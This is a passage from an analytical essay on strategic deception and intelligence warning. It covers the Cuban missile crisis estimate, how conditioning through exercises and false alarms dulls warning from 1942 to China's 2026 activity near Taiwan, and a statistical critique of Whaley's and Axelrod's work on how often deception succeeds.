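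The Soviet government's fallback story was that the weapons were defensive. Most of the weapons Americans could see were defensive, so the Soviets did not need to fake evidence for it. On 4 September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, that no offensive weapons would go to Cuba. The official Soviet news agency said the same publicly a week later. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried private messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys, repeated the assurance in October. One of President Kennedy's advisers later recalled that the president had come to rely on Bolshakov.

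Davis and Grabo explain that such denials were credible because the Soviet Union had to avoid lying constantly to an American president. Because its lies were rare, it could expect some belief when it told one. Deceivers therefore benefit most from a trusted channel the first time they use it to lie.

### True reports among false ones

Secrecy was harder to keep in Cuba than on the ships. Missile carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes as they squeezed through small towns, and residents talked about it. But refugees had been reporting missiles in caves, and Chinese and African troops, well before any missile arrived. Clark (2021), in *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts the number of human-source reports of missiles before the crisis at about 3,500. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, later judged that six of them were accurate. That is about one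 in 580, so a single sighting was very weak evidence.

Hansen writes that Cuban intelligence exploited the CIA's distrust of exile groups by leaking true information through them. In late September it also let through to Miami some 17,000 intercepted letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles. If so, the Cubans used true reports to deceive the CIA, by passing them through people it did not believe. The evidence is thin. It comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer, and Hansen cautions that no other has published an account. Absher flatly denies that the CIA ignored the exiles and says that some of its best reports came from them. The letters also arrived too late to influence the main American estimate, which the agencies approved on 19 September.

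### The September estimate

Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), concluded that the Soviet Union was mainly trying to protect Fidel Castro's government from the United States. It said that missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union "considerable military advantage," but that a submarine base was more likely and that either one would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date."

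In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Sherman Kent (1964), whose office drafted the estimate, writes that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they argued from Soviet habits and interests. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a review of Kent's article in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) finds that the analysts never tested some of their assumptions.

| Premise of the estimate | What later evidence suggests |
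|---|---|
| The Soviet Union wanted to protect Castro | Probably right. Yesin calls this the main motive, and Smith agrees |
| Soviet leaders knew that an offensive base might provoke an American attack | Partly right, but Smith notes that Khrushchev expected working missiles to prevent an attack |
| The Soviet Union did not station such missiles abroad | Wrong as a general rule. Yesin says that it secretly kept 12 launchers in East Germany for six months in 1959 |
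| Soviet leaders were cautious in a crisis | True of earlier crises, by Kent's account, but not of this one |

The third premise is true in Absher's narrower form, that no such missiles had gone outside the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies. On the first premise, the analysts seem to have understood the motive but still reached the wrong conclusion. Kent admits that they did not ask whether Soviet leaders might see long-range missiles as an even better way to protect Castro.

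McCone disagreed with his own analysts. Between 10 and 23 August he told President Kennedy or his senior advisers four times that he expected offensive missiles. He had noticed that the new anti-aircraft missiles were not guarding airfields, and he inferred that they were meant to stop American aircraft from seeing something else. This was weak evidence, since a government that feared an air attack would want anti-aircraft missiles anyway. McCone added, in a cable to his deputy, that Cuba seemed to be getting more of them than most Soviet allies had. Before the estimate went out, Kent asked everyone in his office for an opinion, and Absher remembers nobody taking McCone's side.

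Smith quotes a scholarly study that found "no interesting general lesson" in McCone's dissent. That seems too harsh, because McCone also drew the right practical conclusion, which was to photograph the island as often as possible.

### Thirty-nine days without photographs

No American aircraft photographed the interior of Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. On 8 September China shot down a Taiwanese U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, feared losing one over Cuba just before the congressional elections. They insisted on flights 25 miles off the coast, and bad weather stopped the first one. McCone was on his honeymoon in France for most of September. In a cable catalogued as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, his headquarters told him that top officials understood that the anti-aircraft missiles,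 once working, might hide later developments. The missiles were already doing so before any had been fired, because fear of losing a U-2 helped keep American aircraft away from the interior.

Absher recalls that the estimators assumed the U-2s had flown and found nothing. Clear photographs of an empty field would have made missiles less likely, but there were no photographs, so the odds had not changed.

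The gap in flights probably did more to delay the discovery than to distort the estimate. According to Absher, Soviet crews began work on the first medium-range sites, near San Cristóbal in western Cuba, between 15 and 20 September. An earlier flight over that area would have shown little, although it might have caught some digging at Guanajay, where work on a site for longer-range missiles had started at the beginning of the month. After 20 September, each week without a flight gave the crews more time to build unseen.

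### Finding the missiles

On 15 September an agent in Cuba mailed a letter written in secret ink. It named four towns surrounding a guarded area in the west of the country, where the work was "believed to be concerned with missiles." The CIA distributed the report on 18 September, a day before the estimate and too late to affect it. On 27 September it distributed a second report, from a refugee who had seen a long object on a trailer in Havana. The refugee had drawn the object's tail fin and picked out the right missile from photographs.

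Such reports moved slowly inside the government. In May McCone had told analysts to check refugee reports against aerial photographs where possible. They took this as a ban on publishing anything that photographs had not confirmed, which became a serious obstacle once the flights stopped. In internal comments held by the National Security Archive, CIA officials conceded that the ban had prolonged skepticism "until the eleventh hour." This is hard to reconcile with Kent's statement that the new information went promptly to policymakers.

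When McCone came home and saw a map of what the U-2s had covered, he pressed the White House to resume flights over the interior, starting with the area the agent had described. On 14 October, Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs there in six minutes.

Analysts recognized the site from its layout. Yesin explains that crews had to place the launch pad, the transport cart and the machine that raised the missile in a straight line, and U-2s had photographed the same arrangement at Soviet bases before 1960. No missile was visible at Guanajay, but analysts identified the type because the works "closely resemble" known Soviet sites, according to an October evaluation published by the State Department.

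Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, had also photographed the missiles' secret manuals. Analysts could use these to estimate when each site would be ready to fire, and so how long Kennedy had to act. CIA's document collection *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* notes that many evaluations of the missiles drew on Penkovsky's material. Penkovsky could not warn of the operation itself, because he had come under suspicion by that summer and lost touch with his best sources.

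Soviet commanders knew that U-2s had flown over the Soviet Union, yet they built the Cuban sites to the usual pattern. India departed from its usual pattern at Pokhran once it knew what satellites had seen. Yesin blames secrecy and haste for the poor concealment in Cuba. Secrecy had protected the missiles at sea, but it helped expose them on land because so few officers knew of the plan that none of them was an expert in hiding missiles, and the units arrived with camouflage nets made for northern pine forests. They also had to finish by 1 November with too little digging equipment.

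### What the Americans still missed

By late October about 41,900 Soviet troops were in Cuba, according to Hansen, roughly four times the American estimate. The first nuclear warheads had landed on 4 October, but in another evaluation published by the State Department, analysts reported "no positive evidence" of any on the island. They did not know that the Soviet plan included nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Absher lists 80 nuclear cruise missiles for coastal defense, 12 warheads for short-range rockets and six bombs for light bombers. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, adds nuclear torpedoes, and judges that these errors would have been devastating for American forces in the invasion that Kennedy's military advisers were urging. Yesin also says that one of the six medium-range launch positions escaped detection.

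Analysts using photographs were much better at finding large fixed sites with a known layout than at finding men or warheads, which can be kept in ordinary buildings.

### Did deception cause the failure?

Hansen thinks that it largely did, and that analysts trained to expect deception could have uncovered the plan long before October. He complains that the official review of February 1963, which described a "near-total intelligence surprise," never mentioned deception. Kent blamed the error on Khrushchev's recklessness. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote, and argued that no method can predict when an adversary is about to make one. As Smith observes, Kent's article does not attribute any of the error to Soviet deception.

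The dates support Kent's account of the belief's origin. The CIA already thought it "unlikely that the Bloc will provide Cuba with strategic weapon systems" in an estimate of 21 March (CIA, 1962), before Soviet envoys put the plan to Castro at the end of May. The September estimate's conclusions cite the Soviet public statement of 11 September as a sign of support for Castro, not as a reason to doubt that missiles were coming. The agencies would probably have written much the same estimate without any Soviet lies.

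The analysts could not have written their estimate if the missiles had traveled on deck. Davis and Grabo called the deception plan "not very complicated" because it consisted only of false statements and strict security about the shipments. They considered the security a masterpiece, with no specific leak about the plan or the cargo below deck. The best account of the case seems to be that the analysts misjudged Khrushchev on their own, and Soviet denial kept from them the evidence that would have corrected them. The lies seem to have mattered less, though they may have made Kennedy's advisers more comfortable about keeping the U-2s away.

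Cuba therefore supports Magruder's principle, but it also shows why the principle is hard to test. When a deceiver reinforces something the target already believes, the target might have kept believing it without the deception, so a count of successful deceptions will include some that made no difference.

Kent also defended the estimate by arguing that analysts who always report the worst case soon lose their audience. Smith replies that the estimators could at least have stated their assumptions openly. Kent may have been right that missiles were unlikely on the evidence of 19 September, but even a 10% chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba was reason enough to risk a U-2 flight. Analysts alert to deception would have had the same few reports that day, but they might have asked when a U-2 had last flown over the island.

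## Repeated exercises and false alarms

After Cuba, Sherman Kent worried that analysts who always report the worst case soon lose their audience. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people discount the next warning. An adversary can produce the same inattention through conditioning, which means repeating a harmless version of an operation until it looks routine. Conditioning weakens the sign as evidence, because landing craft that gather every month are a poor indicator of a landing, whereas under the cry-wolf effect the evidence is as good as before but people stop acting on it. The two often occur together, since responding to the first few exercises produces false alarms.

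### Where to set the alarm

Suppose Belland watches Arvia's port for three independent signs of a landing. Each sign appears in 80% of real preparations and in 10% of weeks without them. Arvia prepares a landing in one week out of 1,000, or about once in nineteen years. Belland has to choose an alarm threshold, the number of signs it must see before it mobilizes.

| Signs required | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms in 1,000 weeks | Chance that an alarm is real | False alarms if Arvia also holds 100 exercises |
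|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 271 | 0.4% | 344 |
| Two | 90% | 28 | 3% | 125 |
| Three | 51% | 1 | 34% | 101 |

A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. The two-sign rule catches nine attacks in ten and gives a false alarm in fewer than 3% of weeks with no attack, but attacks are so rare that 97% of its alarms are false.

The best threshold depends on how the harm from a surprise landing compares with the harm from a mobilization. Suppose that one mobilization does 1 unit of harm, and that a surprise landing does 100 units more than one that Belland's army was ready for. Over the 1,000 weeks, the two-sign rule leads to about 39 units of harm on average, 29 from mobilizations and 10 from the remaining risk of surprise. The three-sign rule leads to about 50 and the one-sign rule to about 273, so two signs is the right choice. Three would be better only if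 surprise added less harm than about 71 mobilizations.

Ten false alarms in a row are poor evidence that anything is wrong with the rule, because even when it is working perfectly, any ten alarms in a row have a 73% chance of all being false. Leaders who have just been through ten false alarms will still be tempted to ask for a third sign, which cuts the chance of catching the attack to 51%.

The last column of the table shows conditioning. Arvia holds exercises in 100 of the innocent weeks and displays all three signs each time. Belland now loses 136 units under the two-sign rule and 150 under the three-sign rule. If it never mobilizes, it loses only 100, the loss from one surprise, so never mobilizing has become the best policy. Belland's leaders can therefore rationally ignore the signs. Arvia may need little extra effort to achieve this, because its troops need the training anyway.

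### Jamming in the Channel, 1942

In early 1942 three large German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, were at Brest in occupied France, where British aircraft kept bombing them. The short route back to Germany ran through the Strait of Dover, within range of British coastal radar. Sudden jamming on the day they sailed would have hidden the ships, but it would also have alerted the radar operators.

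General Wolfgang Martini, who headed the German air force's signals service, therefore had his stations start jamming the British sets weeks early, for a few minutes at a time and then a little longer each day. The British operators put the interference down to atmospheric conditions. When the full jamming came on 12 February, it seemed only somewhat worse than usual. The method works on people who compare each day only with the one before, so an operator who compared that morning with one in December would have noticed a large change.

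The jamming hid only the time of the passage. Ten days earlier the Admiralty had judged that the ships would probably try the Channel, but it expected them to pass Dover in the dark. They left Brest late in the evening and passed Dover at about noon. The British also missed the ships for other reasons. Overnight the radar failed on two patrol aircraft, and a third turned back early because of fog. Two fighter pilots finally saw the ships at about 10:40, but they kept radio silence and reported only after landing, half an hour later. All three ships reached Germany, although two of them hit mines. If the patrol aircraft had found the ships during the night, the morning's jamming would have mattered much less, so Martini's jamming explains only part of the German success.

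### The "exercises" of 1968

In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union wanted to end the reforms of Alexander Dubček's Communist government in Czechoslovakia. It moved forces toward the border and announced a series of exercises as cover. One in late July, supposedly a test of supply services, gave an innocent explanation for calling up reservists and requisitioning civilian trucks, both standard items on an indicator list. Soviet and allied troops invaded on the night of 20 August.

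Many American analysts accepted the announcements more or less at face value, according to Davis and Grabo. The Soviet Union had announced its major exercises in Europe for years, and some exercise had always taken place at the stated time and place. Even after the invasion, some reviews still described the exercises as real and gave their scenarios, which came entirely from the Soviet press.

This record of accurate announcements was weaker evidence than it looked, because it came from years in which the Soviet Union was not about to invade anyone in Europe. It could not show what the Soviet Union would announce before an invasion. A government planning an invasion has every reason to announce an exercise, so the announcement was about as likely whether or not an invasion was coming (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

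The Soviet Union had probably not built this record to exploit it. Davis and Grabo call the whole deception effort elementary, with no KGB disinformation campaign and no attempt to hide what Moscow wanted in Prague. Conditioning therefore does not require years of planning, because a deceiver can use credibility it earned honestly, as the Soviet Union had also done with its denials about Cuba.

### Egypt and Israel, 1973

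Israel had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the 1967 war. Its standing army was small, and its reservists needed about two days to mobilize, so it depended heavily on warning. In the spring of 1973, troop movements and reports from well-placed sources pointed to an Egyptian and Syrian attack in mid-May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, took the reports more seriously and ordered a partial mobilization and an alert that lasted into August. No attack came, and accounts put the cost at anywhere from about $10 million to $35 million.

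Egypt called up and released reservists some twenty times in 1973, and it exercised repeatedly along the Suez Canal. On 1 October it began another exercise, Tahrir 41. It let officers apply for leave to make a pilgrimage to Mecca, and on 4 October it made a show of sending some reservists home. Israeli military intelligence described the build-up as an exercise.

Some of the evidence did not fit the view that Egypt was only holding an exercise. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant on the intelligence staff of Israel's southern command, wrote two papers that week arguing that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. Soviet aircraft began flying out the families of Soviet advisers, which an Egyptian exercise would not have required. On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves, and Zeira still thought war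 unlikely. Early the next morning an Egyptian source told Israel that the attack would come that day. It began at two in the afternoon, only hours after mobilization started.

Davis and Grabo had described this kind of failure to American planners a year and a half earlier. They said that in a crisis many indications never reach the senior levels of intelligence, especially if they support an unpopular view. They also said that an analyst who sees through a deception will quite likely be in the minority.

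The false alarm in May probably contributed to the surprise, but its effect is easy to overstate. Even before May, Zeira had thought war unlikely because he believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. The quiet summer mainly raised his standing relative to Elazar's, and it was weak grounds for that. If Elazar had put the chance of war in May at 50% and Zeira had put it at 5%, a quiet May would have been 50% likely on Elazar's view and 95% likely on Zeira's, a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 in Zeira's favor.

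### Attacks that someone called off

Elazar may have been right. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later wrote that he had never intended to attack in May and had staged the crisis to mislead Israel, but other accounts hold that he planned an attack for the spring and postponed it. A postponed attack and a bluff would have looked much the same to Israel, which would have counted either as a false alarm.

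In the winter of 1939–40, Hitler set and postponed his attack in the west more than two dozen times. Hans Oster, an officer in German military intelligence who opposed Hitler, passed a series of dates to Gijsbertus Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. The warnings reflected real plans, but date after date went by without an invasion. By the evening of 9 May 1940, when Sas reported that the attack would come the next morning, the Dutch command had little faith in him.

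A warning can also lead an adversary to cancel its plans. If the American protest of 1995 did stop India from testing, the analysts who noticed the cables at Pokhran succeeded, even though the test they warned of never happened. To judge past alarms fairly, a government has to find out whether the adversary was really preparing to act, which may take years.

### China's exercises around Taiwan

China's military flew into Taiwan's air defense identification zone, where Taiwan asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves, 20 times in 2019 and 3,075 times in 2024, according to *Chapter 11* (2025) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, said in a speech that a Chinese summer exercise had grown from one brigade in 2021 to six in 2022 and 42 in 2024, according to Defense One's *China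 is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says* (2025). In the same speech, he worried that "the fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning" (Taipei Times, 2025).

Most officials who have spoken publicly think warning time has shrunk. USCC cites American and Taiwanese officers who believe China could impose a blockade within "a matter of hours." The commission was most concerned about China's unannounced exercises, such as one in December 2024 with nearly 90 ships, because they make real preparations harder to recognize. It saw no sign of an imminent attack but wrote, in a passage quoted by the Taipei Times (2025), that the United States and its allies could no longer assume "ample time to prepare."

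Taiwan's warning time depends not only on how fast China could act but also on what Taiwan's agencies can see beforehand, and the evidence on what they can see is more encouraging. On the morning of 29 December 2025, China announced an exercise called Justice Mission 2025 and claimed to have begun simulated strikes about an hour later. Taiwan counted 89 aircraft and 28 ships that day, and 27 rockets landed in nearby waters the next day. Chinese state media called it a snap exercise, but Taiwan's intelligence agencies had noticed unusual activity several days earlier, according to Reed, Connell and Walberg in *Creeping Closer*. They read the exercise as an attempt to wear down confidence rather than as preparation for immediate invasion, although the Jamestown Foundation thought it went further than earlier exercises in rehearsing invasion tasks, including the seizure of outlying islands.

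In early November 2026 China massed more than 100 vessels across the western Pacific without announcing an exercise, according to a Taiwanese security official quoted in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The official said the deployment was larger than the one for Justice Mission. 洪 (2026) reports in *美智庫示警：解放軍動員三大戰區模擬孤立台灣* that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, suggested China might want such activity to look routine so that its opponents have less time to notice preparations for a blockade or invasion. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, thinks the activity was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. That would be only partly reassuring, since unrelated operations can also hide preparations.

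In the air, however, routine activity has declined. *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 2,264 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in the first ten months of 2026, about half as many as in the same months of 2025. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 294 in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than a year earlier. Less routine activity makes a sudden surge easier to notice, which is the opposite of what conditioning does. Even the earlier growth was much less gradual than Martini's jamming. In May 2025, Paparo said, "Well, it's a rapid boil. We notice quick change" (The Washington Times, 2025).

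The argument that warning would be shorter is strongest for a blockade, which China could begin with ships and aircraft already near Taiwan. An invasion would also need large numbers of troops, transport ships and supplies, which routine patrols would not account for.

### Remedies and what they cost

Analysts can look for things that a real operation needs and an exercise can do without, such as stocks of blood. American officials were watching for these before they correctly warned of Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Suppose that Arvia brings blood to the port in 80% of real preparations and in 5% of all other weeks, including exercises. If Belland mobilizes only when it sees blood and at least two of the original signs, its false alarms fall from 125 to about 6. Its chance of catching the attack also falls, from 90% to 72%, but the total cost drops from 136 units to 35.

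This remedy requires someone to study many dull exercises closely enough to know what is normal. It also loses value as exercises become more complete. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that Justice Mission involved no aircraft carriers, and inferred that China was practicing only part of a blockade. In November 2026 a Chinese carrier group was at sea during the surge, and no blockade followed. An analyst who had treated carriers as the sign of a real blockade would have had a false alarm.

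Governments can also decide in advance how to respond to an exercise, so that nobody has to argue in a crisis about whether it differs from the last one. *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) describes how Taiwanese troops practiced moving quickly to a wartime footing in June 2026. Taiwan's defense minister, Wellington Koo, has told the military to be ready to raise its alert level rapidly in case an exercise turns into an attack, according to ThePrint.

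This policy is easier to sustain when the response is less burdensome. If sending troops to their posts burdened Belland a tenth as much as mobilizing and prevented half the harm of a surprise, Belland could do it every time it saw two signs, including during exercises. Its total loss would be about 68 units, compared with 100 if it did nothing. But Arvia could then trigger the response whenever it liked, tire out Belland's troops and learn where they go. Arvia might also mistake the deployment for the start of an attack on itself.

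Davis and Grabo proposed that operational planners ask analysts for a detailed list of all available indications, including those that do not fit the accepted view. This requires little beyond the planners' time, though much of what they read will be noise. In October 1973, such a request might have brought Siman-Tov's papers to Elazar in time to call up the reserves.

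## How often deception is used and how often it works

Historians remember Cuba and the Channel passage because the victim was caught off guard, so such cases cannot show how common deception is or how often it fails. Measuring either requires counts of many operations, including unremarkable ones. Most of the counts quoted by writers on deception go back to one researcher, Barton Whaley, and they support weaker conclusions than people usually draw from them.

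### Whaley's 168 battles

*Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) covers 168 military operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. Whaley tried to include every case of strategic surprise or deception in those wars, meaning surprise or deception on the scale of a campaign, and found 68. He added 47 tactical examples and 53 battles with no specific evidence of surprise or deception, which he chose to give the sharpest possible contrast.

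| Group | Surprise and deception | Surprise only | Deception only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic cases | 49 | 11 | 7 | 0, by design |
| Tactical examples | 25 | 19 | 3 | 0, by design |
| Contrast group | 0, by design | 0, by design | 0, by design | 53 |

(One strategic case, the invasion of Czechoslovakia, came too late for this table.)

The best-known statistic from Whaley's study is that deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82% of strategic surprises and 57% of tactical ones. That wording comes from a summary of Whaley's work that the CIA's journal printed with the 1972 paper by Davis and Grabo. The table in Whaley's book shows only that the attacker used deception in 49 of 60 strategic surprises (82%) and 25 of 44 tactical ones (57%), whether or not it caused the surprise. Elsewhere, Whaley credits deception with directly helping to achieve strategic surprise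 in 41 of 53 cases (77%).

Whaley attributed at most 4 of 61 strategic surprises mainly to secrecy. In these cases, the attacker used no deception and the victim had no warning. In about seven others, the attacker also used no deception, and the victim was surprised even though warnings got out.

The 4 in 61 figure is a poor measure of how much denial matters, because Whaley's method counts an operation under deception if the attacker used any, even if the operation succeeded mostly through secrecy. The Soviet shipment of missiles to Cuba, for example, would count as deception, although secrecy probably mattered more there than the lies.

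### What the counts leave out

Measuring how much deception helps requires comparing attacks that used it with attacks that did not. Whaley's strategic cases cannot provide this comparison because his list excluded operations with neither surprise nor deception. All 11 listed cases without deception therefore ended in surprise.

Adding the tactical examples and the contrast group gives more sensible results. Surprise then occurs in 74 of 84 operations with deception (88%) and in 30 of 83 without it (36%). But the 36% depends on how many uneventful battles Whaley chose to include. With 106 instead of 53, it would have been 22%. The 1972 summary quotes Whaley as saying that deception makes surprise eight times more likely, while these counts give a ratio of about 2.4. Little can be inferred from either number about war in general. Whaley warned in the preface that the selected groups were of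 "uncertain typicality" and that no statistically valid judgment about other battles was possible.

Whaley's search method also pushed the figures up. Only six of the cases were already labeled as deception when he found them. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to "look closely for deception—even faint hints of possible deception" whenever a source reported surprise. This is a good way to find deceptions that historians have missed, but it finds them mainly in battles that ended in surprise.

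An uneven search for deception can make it seem linked to surprise when it is not. Suppose that 100 attacks achieve surprise and 100 do not, and that 60 in each group involved deception, so that deception made no difference. A researcher who finds 90% of the deceptions in the first group and half of those in the second will record 54 and 30. Attacks with recorded deception will then seem to achieve surprise 64% of the time, and attacks without it 40%.

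The skill of commanders is another complication. Whaley named seven twentieth-century leaders who were personally involved in deception, including Churchill, Rommel and MacArthur, and described them all as unorthodox and imaginative. Such leaders might well have surprised their enemies without deceiving them, by attacking sooner or from a less likely direction.

The same problem affects the figures on how much surprise helps an attacker. According to the 1972 summary, the attacker lost one of 50 battles that began with intense surprise and 30 of 50 that began with none. The average casualty ratio favored the attacker by 15 to 1 with surprise and by 1.7 to 1 without it. But a single extreme battle can distort an average of ratios. For example, nine battles at 5 to 1 and one at 100 to 1 also average about 15 to 1. Surprise almost certainly helps an attacker, but these figures probably overstate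 the benefit.

### The 1980 figures

By 1979 Whaley had enlarged the collection to 232 battles from 20 wars, ending in 1973. A CIA-sponsored report from 1980, *Deception Maxims*, used a set of 232 engagements to test some traditional beliefs about deception. Regens and Vandepeer (2023) still cite the report for Magruder's principle in *Piercing the Veil of Darkness*, where they call it the CIA's handbook on deception.

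| Type of case | Cases with surprise | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deception used | 129 of 138 | 93% |
| No deception | 27 of 86 | 31% |
| Deception matched the target's beliefs | 106 of 110 | 96% |
| Deception did not match them | 17 of 21 | 81% |
| One or more false alerts beforehand | 24 of 26 | 92% |
| No false alerts | 132 of 198 | 67% |

The difference between 93% and 31% is large, but the lower figure may again mostly reflect which battles Whaley chose. It comes from 59 engagements with neither deception nor surprise. If the enlarged set kept the 53 battles that Whaley had picked for having neither, they make up almost all of that group.

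An uneven search for deception is less likely to explain the whole difference. Researchers found deception in 83% of the engagements with surprise and in 9 of the 68 (13%) without it. If it had been equally common in both groups, about 56 of those 68 would have involved deception, and researchers would have missed about 47 of them, which is a lot even for a cursory search.

The 93% figure depends on how many failed deceptions are missing, though not on the contrast group. A set of engagements leaves out deceptions that led to no battle. In 1943, for example, the British and Americans staged Operation Cockade, a series of sham threats to invade western Europe, to try to hold German forces there. The Germans largely ignored it, and no battle followed. Whaley's 1969 collection included seven operations without a battle, such as Germany's pretense that it still meant to invade Britain after September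 1940, but Cockade was not among them. Nobody knows how many such failures there were, but adding thirty more would lower the rate from 93% to 77%.

Surprise is also only part of what a deceiver wants. Daniel and colleagues separate three aims: to change what the target believes, to change what the target does, and to benefit from what the target does. They note that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first, and argue that the third is the proper test. Even if American analysts had believed every part of India's supposed diversion at Chandipur, it would have failed that test unless it also drew their attention away from Pokhran. Daniel and colleagues still conclude that deception almost always brings some advantage, but they relied on well-documented wartime cases, which again probably omit forgotten failures.

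The figures on Magruder's principle support it only weakly. Deceptions that matched the target's beliefs failed in 4 of 110 cases and those that did not match failed in 4 of 21, so the comparison depends on eight failures. If two of the four failed deceptions in the smaller group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 90%. Researchers also had to judge, years later, what the target had believed, and a researcher who knows that a deception worked will easily find a belief that it exploited.

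The 81% may be the more unexpected figure, since even deceptions that went against the target's beliefs usually came with surprise. This could mean beliefs are easier to change than Magruder's principle implies, or just that planners attempt such deceptions only when they have unusually good channels.

### False alerts and Fridays

The last two rows of the table show that surprise was much more common after false alerts. The cry-wolf effect could explain this, but so could deception, because the attacker had also used deception in 23 of the 26 cases with false alerts (88%), compared with only 58% of the cases without them.

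To separate the effect of false alerts from that of deception, one can estimate how often surprise would have occurred without false alerts if deception had been as common as it was with them. Among operations without false alerts, about 93% of those with deception achieved surprise, compared with about 30% of those without it. Weighting these rates by 88% and 12%, the shares with and without deception among operations with false alerts, gives about 85%. Adjusting for deception therefore removes most of the gap between 67% and 92%, leaving a difference equivalent to two battles out of 26.

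This does not prove that false alerts have no effect. Some were probably part of the deception, so it makes little sense to ask what those alerts did on their own. The data cannot separate false alerts from deception, and 26 cases would be too few even if they could.

Whaley's 1969 data give good reason for caution about patterns of this size. Surprise occurred in 17 of the 20 cases preceded by false alerts (85%), compared with 59% of the others. It also occurred in 12 of the 14 operations that began on a Friday (86%), compared with 60% of those that began on other days. Whaley could not explain the Friday result, but noted that armies in the First World War seemed to avoid Fridays, perhaps out of superstition. Anyone who compares surprise with the weekday, the weather, the schedule and a dozen other things will find a few striking patterns by chance. False alerts are a more plausible cause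 of surprise than Fridays, but because of cases such as the Dutch one in 1940 and hardly at all because of the count.

In the same study, about 44% of the operations began later than their commanders had first planned, and only 5% began early. A spy who correctly reports the planned date of an attack therefore has nearly an even chance of appearing wrong. At least 5 of Whaley's 17 cases of surprise after false alerts included authentic warnings of attacks that the enemy had postponed.

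### A random sample

In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew 40 historical battles at random and found deception in 30–53% of operations. Skeffington presents this as a challenge to earlier estimates of more than 80%.

The two results are compatible because they are percentages of different totals. Whaley's 82% is the share of strategic surprises that involved deception, while Skeffington's figure is the share of all operations that did. Suppose that 40 of 100 attacks use deception, and that 36 of those 40 achieve surprise, as do 8 of the other 60. Skeffington would find deception in 40% of the attacks. Whaley, looking only at the 44 surprises, would find it in 36, or 82%.

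Skeffington's result shows that readers were wrong to take Whaley's figure to mean that four in five military operations use deception. An analyst who thinks Arvia may be about to attack should start nearer to Skeffington's figure when estimating how likely Arvia is to use deception. Whaley's figure is a better starting point for an investigator who already knows that Belland was surprised and wants to know why.

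Random sampling avoids choosing battles for their outcomes, but 40 is a small sample. If 16 of them had involved deception, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. A random sample also includes obscure battles whose records may be too thin to show deception, which would make the estimate too low. With only 12 to 21 deceptions in the sample, it would also be hard to say how often deception works. A researcher would need a much larger random sample to measure that, and would have to search equally hard for deception in every battle without knowing the outcome.

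Deception may also be more common when more is at stake. Whaley's figures suggest this, since he found deception in 82% of the strategic surprises and 57% of the tactical ones, although the tactical examples were only a selection. There is also a theoretical reason to expect it.

### Saving a deception for when it counts

Deception often uses up the means that made it possible. A double agent who passes on one important lie may never be believed again. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a government should use such a resource and when it should save it for something more important. The question also applies to cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes in an army's standard procedures.

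Suppose an Arvian diplomat gives Belland private assurances, which have always been true. Each year one matter comes up on which Arvia could lie through this diplomat. The stake is how much that matter is worth. If Arvia tells the truth, it gives up the stake. If it lies, it gains some multiple of the stake, but Belland will probably stop believing the diplomat. Arvia knows this year's stake and how often large and small ones occur, but not when the next large one will come. In Axelrod's model, Arvia's best policy is to lie only when the stake reaches a set threshold.

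| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a year's stake reaches the threshold | 5% |
| S | Average stake in the years that reach it | 100 |
| s | Average stake in the years that do not | 1 |
| E | Gain from a lie, as a multiple of the stake | 2 |
| Q | Chance that Belland still trusts the diplomat after a lie | 20% |
| D | Share of the diplomat's future value that Arvia loses each year anyway, because the diplomat may retire or because later gains count for less | 5% |
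| V | Total value of the diplomat to Arvia under this policy | To be found |

With probability p, Arvia lies this year. It gains E·S on average and keeps a diplomat worth V next year with probability Q. With probability 1 − p it tells the truth, loses s on average, and keeps the diplomat. Next year's value counts for only 1 − D of its full amount. So:

*V = p·[E·S + (1 − D)·Q·V] + (1 − p)·[−s + (1 − D)·V]*

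Moving every term with V to the left side and dividing gives:

*V = [E·p·S − (1 − p)·s] / [D + (1 − D)(1 − Q)·p]*

The numerator is the average gain per year, and the denominator is the rate at which the resource wears out. *Deception Maxims* prints the same formula but defines S and s as plain integrals over the stakes. Taken literally, those definitions would count the probabilities p and 1 − p twice, so S and s must be averages.

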